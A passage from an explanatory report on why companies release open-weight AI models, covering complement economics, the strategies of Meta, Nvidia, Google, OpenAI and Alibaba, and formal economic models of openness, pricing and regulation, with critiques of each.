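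Suppose buyers need both a model and a service to go with it, such as computing power. They buy 100 − *p* units, where *p* is the combined price, and neither product costs anything to supply. If another company charges 40 for the model, a service seller that charges *s* sells 60 − *s* units and earns *s*(60 − *s*). The seller earns the most, 900, by charging 30. If the model is free, the seller earns *s*(100 − *s*), which is highest at a price of 50, when it earns 2,500. The seller would therefore gain from giving a model away if doing so cost it less than 1,600.

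Buyers also gain, because the combined price falls from 70 to 50 even though the service costs more than before. The company that sold the model used to earn 40 × 30 = 1,200 and now earns nothing.

The service seller gains much less from a free model if it has rivals, because the rivals also benefit without paying for it. Suppose several equal sellers each decide how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where buyers buy all of it. With two sellers and a model that costs 40, each supplies 20 units at a price of 20 and earns 400. If the model is free, each earns about 1,111.

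| Service sellers | Each earns if the model costs 40 | Each earns if the model is free | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,111 | 711 |
| 4 | 144 | 400 | 256 |
| 9 | 36 | 100 | 64 |

Giving away a model that costs 1,000 to train would be worthwhile for the only seller of a complementary product, but not for one of two equal sellers. If sellers undercut each other until the price reaches cost, they earn nothing whether or not they release a model, so none of them has a reason to pay to train one. The theory therefore applies best to companies that dominate the market for the complementary product.

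Where customers get the model also matters. A company that makes both the model and the service can sell the two together for 50 and earn the full 2,500 without publishing anything. Meta can do this because people who use an assistant inside WhatsApp never need the weights, but Nvidia can't easily do it because its customers buy chips and then need models to run on them. Cheap complements may explain why Meta wants a good model of its own, but they don't explain nearly as well why it would let others download it.

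### Other motives

Companies have stated several other motives for publishing models, and observers have inferred one more.

| Motive | How a release could help | Who has stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips or cloud computing | People with free models need machines to run them | Alibaba; Nvidia less directly |
| Improving the company's own tools | Outsiders fix and speed up the software and share the results | Meta |
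| Recruiting | Researchers like others to see and use their work | Meta |
| Setting a standard | Other companies' tools and products fit the model | Meta |
| Avoiding dependence | No rival can withdraw the technology or restrict its use | Meta |
| National policy | People abroad build on the country's own models | Meta, OpenAI |
| Weakening a rival's prices | Customers won't pay much for something they can get free | Inferred by observers |

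Setting a standard can also weaken a rival. In *Laws of Tech*, the essayist Gwern cites an example from Eric Raymond's 1999 book on open source. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC funded the development of X, a free system for drawing windows on a screen, because it feared that a system from its competitor Sun would become the standard. DEC's explicit goal was to "reset the competition". With X available to everyone, manufacturers had to compete more on hardware, where DEC was strong.

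Some of the best evidence that outsiders improve a company's tools comes from a memo by an engineer at Google, a competitor of Meta. The memo, which leaked in May 2023, argued that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor" when LLaMA's weights became public. Outsiders were improving models built on Meta's architecture, so Meta could put their work directly into its products. The memo gave one engineer's opinion, not Google's policy, but programs such as llama.cpp support its argument. Meta did not pay for llama.cpp, and three years later it listed the program among those that run Muse Spark Open.

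### Meta's changes of course

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He complained about the fees and rules that Apple imposes on companies that make iPhone apps, including Meta, and did not want a maker of closed AI models to gain the same power. He also expected competition to erode any lead quickly, so Meta would give up little by publishing a given model. He added that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta made its money from advertising, whereas OpenAI would lose sales if it published its best model.

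Zuckerberg had also told investors that February that outsiders made the software cheaper to run, that products built to Meta's standard were easier for Meta to use, and that openness helped the company to hire. In the July letter, he cited Meta's publication of its server and data centre designs as a precedent. Suppliers had standardised on those designs, which he said had saved Meta billions of dollars.

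The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports that doubters suspected a different motive. They thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model. Their view is compatible with Zuckerberg's own argument, which stressed that free models cost Meta less than they cost closed competitors. But Zuckerberg did not say that opening up the field was Meta's aim. The doubters inferred this from the company's position in the market.

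Meta began to change course in 2025. Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter* reports that Zuckerberg indicated in a letter that July that Meta would be more selective about what it open-sourced. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) says that the Llama models had underwhelmed Silicon Valley and that Meta turned to proprietary models it could charge for. Meta set up a laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, whom it hired through a $14.3 billion deal with his company, Scale AI.

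The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was closed when it came out in April 2026, and Meta planned a private preview for selected partners. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports that Meta's shares traded up nearly 7%, though they had already been rising. Meta had offered some engineers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Recruitment therefore looks like a weak reason for openness in Meta's case, because the company used high pay to staff a laboratory whose first model was closed.

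On 10 August 2026 Meta changed direction again. It released the small model Muse Glimmer, announced that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and published Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. Much of the 2024 letter was about Meta's own interests, but the essay is mostly about the distribution of power. Zuckerberg argues that no single AI can serve everyone's conflicting values, and that people are safer when many of them have powerful AI and can check one another. He writes that a superintelligent lawyer would give one person an unfair advantage in court if nobody else had one, but that trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone did. He concludes that companies should distribute the technology widely.

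This argument supports giving many people access to AI, which a company can do without publishing weights. In the same essay, Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction in which customers can bid for more computing power, both of which Meta could provide with a closed model. He promises to resume releasing only "some" open models.

In the essay, Zuckerberg also appeals to national interest. He expects open models to account for a large share of global AI use and wants the United States and its allies to lead in them. At the time, America was well behind. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open models and instead asks the US government to loosen the rules on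 training data and distillation.

Meta would benefit directly from those changes. Authors were suing it for using pirated books as training data, and looser rules would also help its closed models. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that openness gives Meta a political argument for support from users and the government, and that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasts Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation by Chinese laboratories. Zuckerberg argues that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe". Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is not fully consistent with this, because it extends the model's restrictions to its outputs.

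In October Meta launched the closed Muse Wonder and, a few days later, published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Kitson reports that Wang cited security and performance to explain the split. Commercial reasons would lead to the same decision. Lambert places Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google, so Meta could sell access to it at a high price. He ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public, so Meta gave up little by opening it.

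Zuckerberg writes in the August essay that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because customers always want the most advanced model. A company that believes this has good reason to sell its newest model and publish an older one. By then, Meta also had more to sell than in 2024. It offered developers paid access to its models, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its personal agent, Muse, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The main reason the 2024 letter gave for why openness cost Meta so little therefore no longer fully applied.

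Meta may not have had a consistent plan. Spolsky explains Netscape's decision to open its browser as a way to sell more servers, then admits that the managers probably had no such strategy and just went along with their programmers. Meta changed its models, laboratory and much of its research staff between 2024 and 2026, and some of the people who chose to open Llama had left by the time the company decided about Muse.

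### Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba

The theory of complements fits Nvidia better than any other company here. Anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, and Nvidia sells most of the chips that data centres use for AI, so Nvidia is close to the first row of the table, where the service seller keeps nearly all of the gain. AMD also benefits when Nvidia publishes a model, but it has a much smaller share of the market.

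Nvidia's data-centre business had sales of $115 billion in the financial year ending January 2025, and the company kept about 75 cents of each dollar of its total revenue after production costs. If a model cost $500 million to develop, Nvidia would recover this with about $670 million in extra chip sales, only 0.6% of that year's data-centre total. Nobody outside the company can measure whether Nemotron has raised sales by that much.

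Nvidia also has reason to want many customers. Gwern compares a company in this position to an arms dealer, who does best by selling to all sides, because two customers can cooperate against the seller more easily than many can. Google already designs its own AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged to use chips from other suppliers. If these three trained all the important models, they could bargain hard with Nvidia or stop buying its chips. Open models support thousands of smaller customers who can't design their own chips.

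The idea that Nvidia releases models to sell more chips is an inference. Publicly, Nvidia presents Nemotron as an open platform for developers, and its managers say that training models helps them design better chips and networks. Nvidia could learn those lessons without publishing the results, so they don't explain why it releases the models. Nvidia also releases datasets and training recipes, which fits the motive of selling chips, because people who use them to train their own models need far more computing than people who only download one.

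Spolsky warned that software makes hardware interchangeable more easily than the reverse. Muse Spark Open illustrates the risk for Nvidia, because Meta tuned it for AMD, Apple and Intel chips as well. Meta spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and gains if chip makers compete on price. Nvidia wants models to be cheap, but whether a free model helps Nvidia or Meta depends on which chips it runs well on.

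Google gives away its Gemma language models while charging for Gemini. It builds Gemma from the research behind Gemini and keeps it small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single server, so customers who want Google's best model still have to pay for it. When Google launched Gemma in 2024, it offered $300 in cloud credits to new customers and up to $500,000 to researchers. This suggests that Google hoped to win cloud customers, but developers can run Gemma just as well elsewhere. Google also makes Android, and a version of Gemma released in 2025 shares its architecture with the Gemini model built into Android phones, so developers who learn to use one can build for the other. Google would lose much more by opening its largest Gemini models, which it sells and uses in its own products.

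OpenAI fits the theory worst, since models are its main product and it has no large chip, cloud or advertising business that would benefit from cheaper models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that openness was not its highest priority. When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, he said he wanted the world to build on an open AI stack made in the United States and based on democratic values. Two weeks earlier, the White House had published a plan that encouraged American companies to release open models.

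OpenAI limited what it gave away. The larger gpt-oss model performed about as well as o4-mini, one of the company's cheaper paid models, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5 two days later as a closed model. It recommended its paid interface to developers who needed images, built-in tools or close integration with its platform. The open models work with the same interface format, so developers can move to the paid ones more easily. OpenAI may have wanted to attract developers who would otherwise start with Qwen or Llama, but outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered compared with the national motive that Altman stated.

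Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and its managers have told investors that open models bring it customers. Someone who starts with a small Qwen model on a laptop may later rent machines to run a larger one, and Alibaba is an obvious place to rent them. But a customer in Ohio can run Qwen on Amazon's cloud and pay Alibaba nothing. Giving models away therefore makes more commercial sense for Alibaba in China, where it is a leading cloud company, than in countries where its competitors' clouds are much larger.

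Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion* reports that Alibaba closed off Qwen3.6-Max the same day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6. By August, Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) counted Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. Alibaba's restrictive terms for the largest Qwen 3.8 model make it harder for other cloud providers to take the income from hosting it.

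### How a model maker can earn from a free model

The simplest way to earn money from an open model is to run it and charge for it, as any other host does. The maker knows the model better than anyone, and it has an advantage for the first few weeks if it delays releasing the weights. Other hosts can make mistakes or compress the model too much, and customers may then blame the model. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, it also published a test suite that checks whether hosts are running it correctly. The suite protects the model's reputation and gives customers a reason to compare cheap hosts with Moonshot's own service.

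A company that gives a model away can also take a share of what cloud companies earn from hosting it. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 that Meta should get part of the revenue when large cloud companies resold Llama. A year later, he wrote that selling access was not Meta's business model. The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* reports that, according to a court filing unredacted in March 2025, Meta received a percentage of the revenue of companies that hosted Llama. These payments are compatible with Zuckerberg's later statement if they were small.

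The paying companies remain unknown. Meta had listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others as hosts, but the filing did not identify which of them had such agreements. In the same case, Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025) allowed Meta to hide the names of its partners but not its spending on generative AI or its revenue estimates.

Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to sign a separate revenue-sharing agreement. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that American companies have signed such agreements, and argues that the payments create a legal risk that a free download does not. If the United States put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American host with a contract would clearly be doing business with a banned company and would have to stop.

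Revenue sharing brings in little unless people use the model heavily. Hosts charge $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. If the maker of a similar model received an illustrative 10% of that, it would get 44 cents per million tokens. To recover $500 million, it would need hosts to sell about 1,100 trillion output tokens, which would take just over three years at a trillion a day. Most customers would have moved to newer models long before then. A share of the charges for input tokens would shorten the period somewhat.

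Other makers sell licences to companies that use their models. MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, lets small companies use its music model for free but charges larger ones. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* lists a professional licence for a fixed monthly fee and an enterprise licence priced by volume. The enterprise licence includes undistilled weights, so large customers pay for better versions of the models as well as legal permission. This resembles Meta's split between Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder, except that MiniMax's enterprise customers can run the better version themselves.

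A maker may find it easier to charge once people depend on its model, but it can demand too much. Gwern gives the example of *Dungeons & Dragons*, whose publisher released the game's core rules under an open licence in 2000, expecting other publishers' games to increase sales of its own rulebook. Many publishers adopted the rules. In 2022 the company tried to impose stricter terms, but it backed down after competitors prepared their own licence and threatened to abandon its material. Model makers face the same problem, which is harder for them because customers can often switch to another free model fairly easily. Lambert considers Meta's complicated licence an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

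### Whether free models can repay their cost

Sceptics argue that the returns from open release cannot cover the cost of leading models. A company can keep improving the same free program for decades, but a model is soon out of date, and its maker has to pay for another expensive training run. Companies that host the model can charge low prices because they never paid to train it. A maker that tries to recover its costs through its own service has to compete with them, unless its licence bars them from offering the model.

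*Kimi* (2026), by the venture-capital firm Wing, estimates that closed laboratories keep more than 80% of the revenue from their paid interfaces after the cost of running the models, while companies serving open models keep 40–45%. If customers spend $250 billion on inference in 2030, the difference is worth about $90 billion a year. Wing expects this money to move from model makers to the companies that sell computing and run the models. These are an investor's rough estimates. Closed laboratories use their margin to pay for training, but most of the margin on an open model goes to the companies that host it.

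Giving away one product to make money from another can fail, as it did for Netscape. The company gave away its browser to sell server software. The browser was extremely popular, but the server software did badly, and AOL abandoned it after buying the company. Llama's history so far is similar in that, according to Nolan, it gave Meta influence over how others built AI, while rivals earned more revenue by selling access to closed models.

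If a company would have trained a model anyway, the cost of training should not be counted as a cost of releasing it, as the sceptics do. Meta needed Muse Spark for its own apps, so the extra cost of opening it is some safety training, lost sales and any help it gives competitors. This cost may be quite small for an older model that is already behind free alternatives.

Meta can also afford to spend heavily. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was $64.6 billion, or about $700 million a day, so a single day's revenue might cover the training of a leading model. But its total expenses were 68% higher than a year earlier, or about 36% higher without a large legal settlement. Investors who accept one free model may object if Meta gives away everything that spending on this scale produces.

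The sceptics' case is much stronger against Moonshot and other start-ups that have no advertising, chip or cloud business to support them. Publishing weights can help them become known, especially abroad, where customers might never have tried a closed model from an unfamiliar Chinese company. Once they are known, they have to earn money from the models themselves, and Moonshot's stricter licence for Kimi K3 is consistent with that need. Continued releases do not prove that the business works, because a start-up can publish expensive models for years without recovering their cost if investors keep funding it.

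None of the large companies has published what its open models cost and earned. The closest available figures are forecasts that became public in the lawsuit against Meta. In 2024 the company forecast generative AI revenue of $2–3 billion for 2025 and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion for 2035. These forecasts cover all of generative AI, and Meta could earn most of that money with closed models.

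## How competition shapes the choice of price and openness

Economists lack the companies' own accounts, so they have used theory and public data to work out when openness is profitable. In practice, a company decides how much of a model to release and what to charge at the same time, and it has to consider what its customers will do when a competitor arrives. Spolsky's argument about complements is simpler, treating a model as either free or for sale. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) analyses the choice of openness and price together.

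### Two periods and a newcomer

In the first period, one company, the incumbent, sells access to a language model. A downstream developer pays it a fee for each unit of use and spends money adapting the model for a product. In the second period, a newcomer offers a rival model, and the developer decides whether to switch.

The incumbent chooses a fee *w*₁, either high or low, and a degree of openness *η*₁, from zero to a maximum *η*ₘ. Openness covers everything that makes the model easier to adapt, including access to the weights, documentation, tools and permissive licence terms. A company can still charge for an open model, as Alibaba does for its Qwen models on its cloud.

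The developer chooses an effort *Q*₁. To keep the algebra simple, this number also stands for the quality of the product and for how much people use it. Adapting the model costs

*C*₁ = *cQ*₁² / (1 + *η*₁)

where *c* sets how expensive adaptation is in general. Doubling the effort quadruples the cost, and openness lowers it. The developer earns *θ* from each unit of use and pays *w*₁ of that to the incumbent, so it picks the effort that maximises (*θ* − *w*₁)*Q*₁ − *C*₁:

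*Q*₁ = (1 + *η*₁)(*θ* − *w*₁) / 2*c*

A lower fee and greater openness both lead the developer to invest more in its product.

In the second period, the cost of adaptation depends on whose model the developer uses:

Staying with the incumbent: *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *kQ*₁)(1 + *η*ₘ)]

Switching to the newcomer: *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *η*₁)(1 + *η*ₘ)]

Here *k* measures learning. A team that has worked with a model for a year knows its weaknesses and how to test it, which makes the next round of work cheaper. The term 1 + *η*₁ appears in the cost of switching because the incumbent's published designs and tools also help the developer adapt a rival's model. For example, DeepSeek built one of its smaller R1 models on a Qwen model, and the same fine-tuning software works with both. Both makers choose maximum openness in the second period because they face no later competitor.

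The newcomer always charges the low fee, and for the values that Xu and colleagues consider, the incumbent has to match it to keep the developer. The two costs then differ in only one factor, and the developer stays if

*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁

In other words, what the developer has learned about the incumbent's model must be worth at least as much as the help that the incumbent's openness gives to switching. Greater openness raises both sides, but it raises the right side faster. A lower first-period fee raises only the left. Substituting the formula for *Q*₁ gives the most open the incumbent can be without losing the developer:

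*η*₁ = *k*(*θ* − *w*₁) / [2*c* − *k*(*θ* − *w*₁)]

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

At any given fee, more openness brings the incumbent more income, as long as it does not cause the developer to leave. The incumbent therefore chooses either the limit described above or full openness, which leaves three strategies worth considering. With Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the developer will leave. With Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness enough to make the developer stay. With Dominate, it charges the low fee, so that the developer uses the model more and learns more. The incumbent can then be fairly open without losing the developer.

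The table applies the paper's formulas to its main numerical example, in which *θ* is 5, *c* is 1, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness is 1.5. The units are arbitrary. Welfare is the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users.

| | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of learning, *k* | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
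| Developer's effort, first period | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Developer's effort, second period | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Model used in the second period | Newcomer's | Incumbent's | Incumbent's |
| Incumbent's total profit | 7.8 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Total welfare | 154 | 56 | 159 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the developer only by restricting openness severely, which would cost more current income than the future business is worth, so it opens the model fully. Once *k* passes 0.192, keeping the developer becomes worthwhile, and openness drops from 1.5 to 0.32. It then rises slowly, because a developer that learns more is less tempted to leave. At *k* = 0.237, the incumbent cuts its fee, the developer's use and learning increase, and openness jumps from 0.42 to 1.14. With other parameter values, one or more of the three strategies may never be the best choice.

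In this example, the incumbent's profit at *k* = 0.20 is only about 1% higher under Defend than under Harvest, but total welfare is almost two-thirds lower. The restriction raises the developer's costs in both periods, and the developer and its users bear most of the welfare loss.

It is hard to tell which strategy a real company is following. Moonshot's stricter licence for Kimi K3 looks somewhat like the Defend strategy, but Xu and colleagues warn that differences in quality, marketing and other products could produce the same patterns.

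### When compulsory openness lowers welfare

If a government required the incumbent to be fully open in the first period, nothing would change under Harvest, since the model is already fully open. Under Defend, the requirement would raise welfare, from 56 to 154 in the example.

Under Dominate, compulsory openness can reduce welfare. Without it, the incumbent charges a low fee to keep the developer. With full openness the developer will leave anyway, so the incumbent raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The developer's first-period effort then falls from 5.4 to 3.1, even though the model is slightly easier to adapt. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, when the developer can adapt the newcomer's model more easily, for a net loss of 4.6, or about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

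Under the formulas, the trap occurs only in a narrow range of *k*, which in the example runs from about 0.257 to 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. Above that, the incumbent could keep the developer even at full openness. A regulator who required openness without knowing *k* would risk losing at most about 9% of welfare under Dominate, but could nearly triple welfare under Defend. These proportions depend on the chosen numbers, but they don't support a general presumption against compulsory openness.

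The trap also occurs only if the developer's experience is nearly useless with another model. Xu and colleagues test this by letting first-period experience also lower the cost of adapting the newcomer's model, with a strength *k̂*. The incumbent then finds it harder to keep the developer and has to restrict openness more, which makes Dominate less profitable. The developer also loses less when compulsory openness leads it to switch, because some of its experience remains useful. The trap disappears once *k̂* exceeds about 0.005, roughly 2% of the values of *k* at which the trap occurs. Dominate disappears above 0.018. Teams that switch models can probably reuse more than this, since they can still use their test questions, cleaned data and records of customer complaints.

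The effect of compulsory openness also depends on the developer's running costs. In a variant with a slightly lower high fee and *k* = 0.26, compulsory openness lowers welfare if the developer has no other costs per unit of use. If the developer pays 0.25 per unit for computing and data, a twentieth of its revenue, the same rule raises welfare, and the trap occurs only when learning is stronger.

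No government requires full openness. The EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law require certain documents and disclosures, some of which go only to regulators or customers, so they help rivals much less. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy closer to the European one, in which the regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and earn legal exemptions. A maker can turn down an exemption and keep its low fee, so this policy is less likely to produce the trap.

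Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to mergers and subsidies. If the incumbent buys the developer, the fee between them disappears, but in the main analysis the merged company can no longer use the newcomer's model. With *k* = 0.10 in the example, a merger lowers second-period effort from 14.1 to 10.2, because the newcomer's model would have been cheaper to adapt. With *k* = 0.20, a merger raises it from 7.5 to 14.1, because the separate developer would have stayed with the incumbent and had to work with a restricted model. If the merged company is allowed to use the newcomer's model for part of its business, the result improves whenever the company chooses to do so.

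A subsidy for using AI can backfire, as compulsory openness can. In a second example, the low fee is 0.8 and the government pays the developer 0.5 per unit of use. If *k* is between about 0.180 and 0.187, the subsidy makes the incumbent switch from Dominate to Defend. The fee rises to 2.5, so the developer pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8 without it, and the model becomes less open. If *k* is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, and all three companies and the users gain, not counting what the government spends.

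### Testing the assumptions

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption Xu and colleagues make is that the developer can get the incumbent's model only from the incumbent, and not from another host or by running it themselves. If full openness includes downloadable weights and permissive terms, other hosts can offer the same model, and an incumbent that raised its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, as the trap requires, would lose much of its business to them. A licence that restricts hosts could protect the high fee, but the paper's definition of openness includes the right to redistribute a model, so a full-openness rule would presumably ban such a restriction. The analysis therefore fits models sold through a paid interface better than models anyone can host.

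Openness jumps suddenly in the analysis because there is only one developer, which either stays or leaves. With thousands of developers who learn at different rates, some would leave and others would stay, so a company's openness would probably change more gradually. Many developers also use several models at once, as Cursor does. Xu and colleagues also assume that the developer considers only current profit when deciding how much to adapt a model. A more cautious developer might limit its dependence on one supplier from the start.

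In the main analysis, the newcomer always enters. When Xu and colleagues make entry costly, the incumbent can also be just closed enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge the high fee in the second period as well. In the example, it does this when entry costs between about 2.8 and 7.0. At those costs, compulsory openness brings in the newcomer and raises welfare even after subtracting the entry cost. When entry is cheaper, the entry cost slightly widens the range in which compulsory openness does harm.

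The assumption of fixed quality is a serious limitation in a market where a better model may appear within weeks. A developer may leave a familiar model because a new one can do things the old one can't, however much it has learned. The assumption also leaves out how compulsory openness could affect investment. The rule cuts the incumbent's profit from 9.5 to 7.8 in the Dominate example, and a company that expects this may spend less on training its next model.

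The incumbent's openness helps customers switch only if the tools and knowledge it publishes work with other models. Xu and colleagues vary the strength of this effect, setting it at 1 in the main analysis. In the example, the incumbent has a reason to restrict openness only if the effect exceeds 2/9, and the trap is possible only if it exceeds 2/3. Between these values, the incumbent may restrict openness, but compulsory openness never lowers welfare. The effect covers only the customer's costs. Rivals could also use a published architecture to build better models, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek's, which would give the incumbent another reason to restrict openness.

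Xu and colleagues do not estimate *k*. They propose an experiment that would assign teams different amounts of practice with one model, then measure the cost of adapting that model and a rival's to the same standard. Until someone runs such an experiment, nobody can say which strategy their theory predicts for a given company.

### The lead over free models

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, lets quality change. In this theory, a company owns some of the software products that could use its model, and other firms own the rest. If the company opens the model, quality in the next period is

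*q*′ = *q* + *ψK* + *φL*

where *q* is current quality, *K* is the computing the company uses, *L* is the computing outsiders use, and *ψ* and *φ* measure how much each improves the model. If the company keeps the model closed, it loses the last term but can charge outsiders for access.

What a company can charge for its model depends on how much better the model is than the best free one. If the lead is small, the company could charge very little for access, so it gains more from outside help and opens the model. Above a certain lead, it does better by keeping the model closed. Even then, it charges less than would maximise its current income, because customers who switched to the free model would help to improve that model. This is similar to the low fee in Dominate.

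Medium-sized companies have the strongest reason to open their models. A small company has few products that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to sell access. A very large one makes most of the improvements itself and gains little from outsiders. Even the biggest technology companies may count as medium-sized in this sense, because language models have so many uses. In Habibi's data, IBM has filed the most patent applications on generating text, but they cover only about a quarter of the technical fields found across all such applications. For Google and Microsoft, the share is about an eighth.

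Habibi tested this theory on 86 models, using their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam marked out of 100. Each additional ten-point lead over the best open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. The score itself made no difference once Habibi accounted for the lead. Models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to be open than those from other profit-making companies. This is consistent with the prediction about size, but it could equally reflect these three companies' advertising and cloud income.

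Meta opened Muse Spark once better free models existed and kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed, which fits the importance of the lead. Moonshot is a clear exception, since it is a small company and Kimi K3 was ahead of every other open model when it was released. Habibi's data also predate DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese releases that followed it.

Habibi tested whether openness attracts outside work by comparing the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of about 4,800 people who contributed to popular projects outside AI. After Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and period. Interest in language models was also growing quickly for other reasons, including ChatGPT. The increase was smaller, but still clear, when Habibi looked only at the weeks before OpenAI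 released GPT-4. Habibi does not claim to have measured LLaMA's exact effect, and more activity on GitHub doesn't necessarily produce anything Meta can use.

The theory also predicts that a company's attitude to other people's open models will depend on its lead. A company with a small lead gains if the open-source community becomes more productive, while one with a large lead gains if the community becomes less productive, for example because of new regulation. A company with a large lead may be sincere when it warns about open models, but its warnings also coincide with its commercial interest.

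### Estimating the benefits of openness

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure how much of the reward for openness comes later. They collected monthly data from Hugging Face for July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six items: weights, licence, training data, architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running.

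Jamison and Yu first estimated how openness affects the number of developers who build on a model. For a model of quality *q*, also on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of openness on the logarithm of the model's relative market share is 6.453 − 14.923*q*. Raising one of the six items by half a point, such as by moving from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, adds 0.083 to the openness score. This increase is associated with about 39% more adoption, relative to the alternatives outside the study, for a model of median quality and about 16% less for the best model in the data. Jamison and Yu suggest that most developers can't run the best models themselves, so the openness of those models is worth less to them.

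They then estimated that having a hundred more developers build on a model was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of its successor, perhaps because the maker learned from their fine-tuning methods and error reports. But the increase could also come from companies spending more on successors to popular models, and the estimate is based on only 62 pairs of models.

Finally, they assumed that each company opens its model until a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in:

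*Y* = *φX*₁ + *νX*₂

*Y* is the cost of slightly more openness, such as easier imitation. *X*₁ is the number of extra developers the added openness attracts now, and *φ* is the value of each to the company. This *φ* is unrelated to Habibi's. *X*₂ reflects the improvement those developers bring to the next model, and *ν* is the value of that improvement. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the costs, so companies must expect most of the return later. Of the four companies they examined separately, only Alibaba had a clearly positive short-run benefit.

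The estimate has a serious problem because nobody observes *Y*. Jamison and Yu infer it by setting *φ* at 2.5 and finding the costs that would explain the companies' choices if they cared only about immediate benefits. They then use these costs to estimate *φ* with future benefits included, and get 0.03, about eighty times lower. The cost figures thus depend on an assumption that the final result rejects. When they fed the new value back into the first step and repeated the process, the numbers did not settle. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed one of the main cost figures from 0.0016 to 211, although future benefits still came out ahead each time.

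Current and future benefits are also hard to separate. Today's extra developers improve the next model, so *X*₂ is almost a multiple of *X*₁, and the two vary separately mainly because some successor models are better than others. If makers of good models have some other reason to be open, the calculation may count it as a future benefit.

Jamison and Yu assume that a company decides how open a model will be long before it knows how popular the model will be. This is plausible for the architecture and training data, but a company can choose a licence on the day of release. It may choose a generous one because it expects developers to like the model. Expected popularity would then cause openness, as well as openness causing popularity.

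Some of the openness scores look wrong. Under Jamison and Yu's rules, the MIT licence earns a full point and Meta's Llama licence earns half a point. Yet they give DeepSeek-R1 half a point for its licence, which Xu and colleagues note is MIT, and Llama 3.2 3B a full point. Models also score higher on the index if people can fine-tune them on ordinary hardware. Small models therefore tend to score as more open, and they attract more derivatives partly because they are small. This could make openness seem more attractive to developers than it is.

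Income from other products could also change the result. In Leisten's theoretical paper *Open (?) AI* (2025), as summarised by Jamison and Yu, a company gains from giving its model away if services such as hosting or business partnerships are profitable enough and if outside applications increase demand for them. Jamison and Yu assume in their main estimate that greater openness does not directly raise what a company earns from such services per developer. If customers pay more for cloud services because they trust an open model, the estimate understates the immediate benefits of openness.

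All 95 models have downloadable weights, so the study compares degrees of openness only among models that are already open. The data does not include companies that kept their weights private, so the estimates cannot show what would have persuaded those companies to publish.

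## Effects on prices, market shares and the lead of closed models

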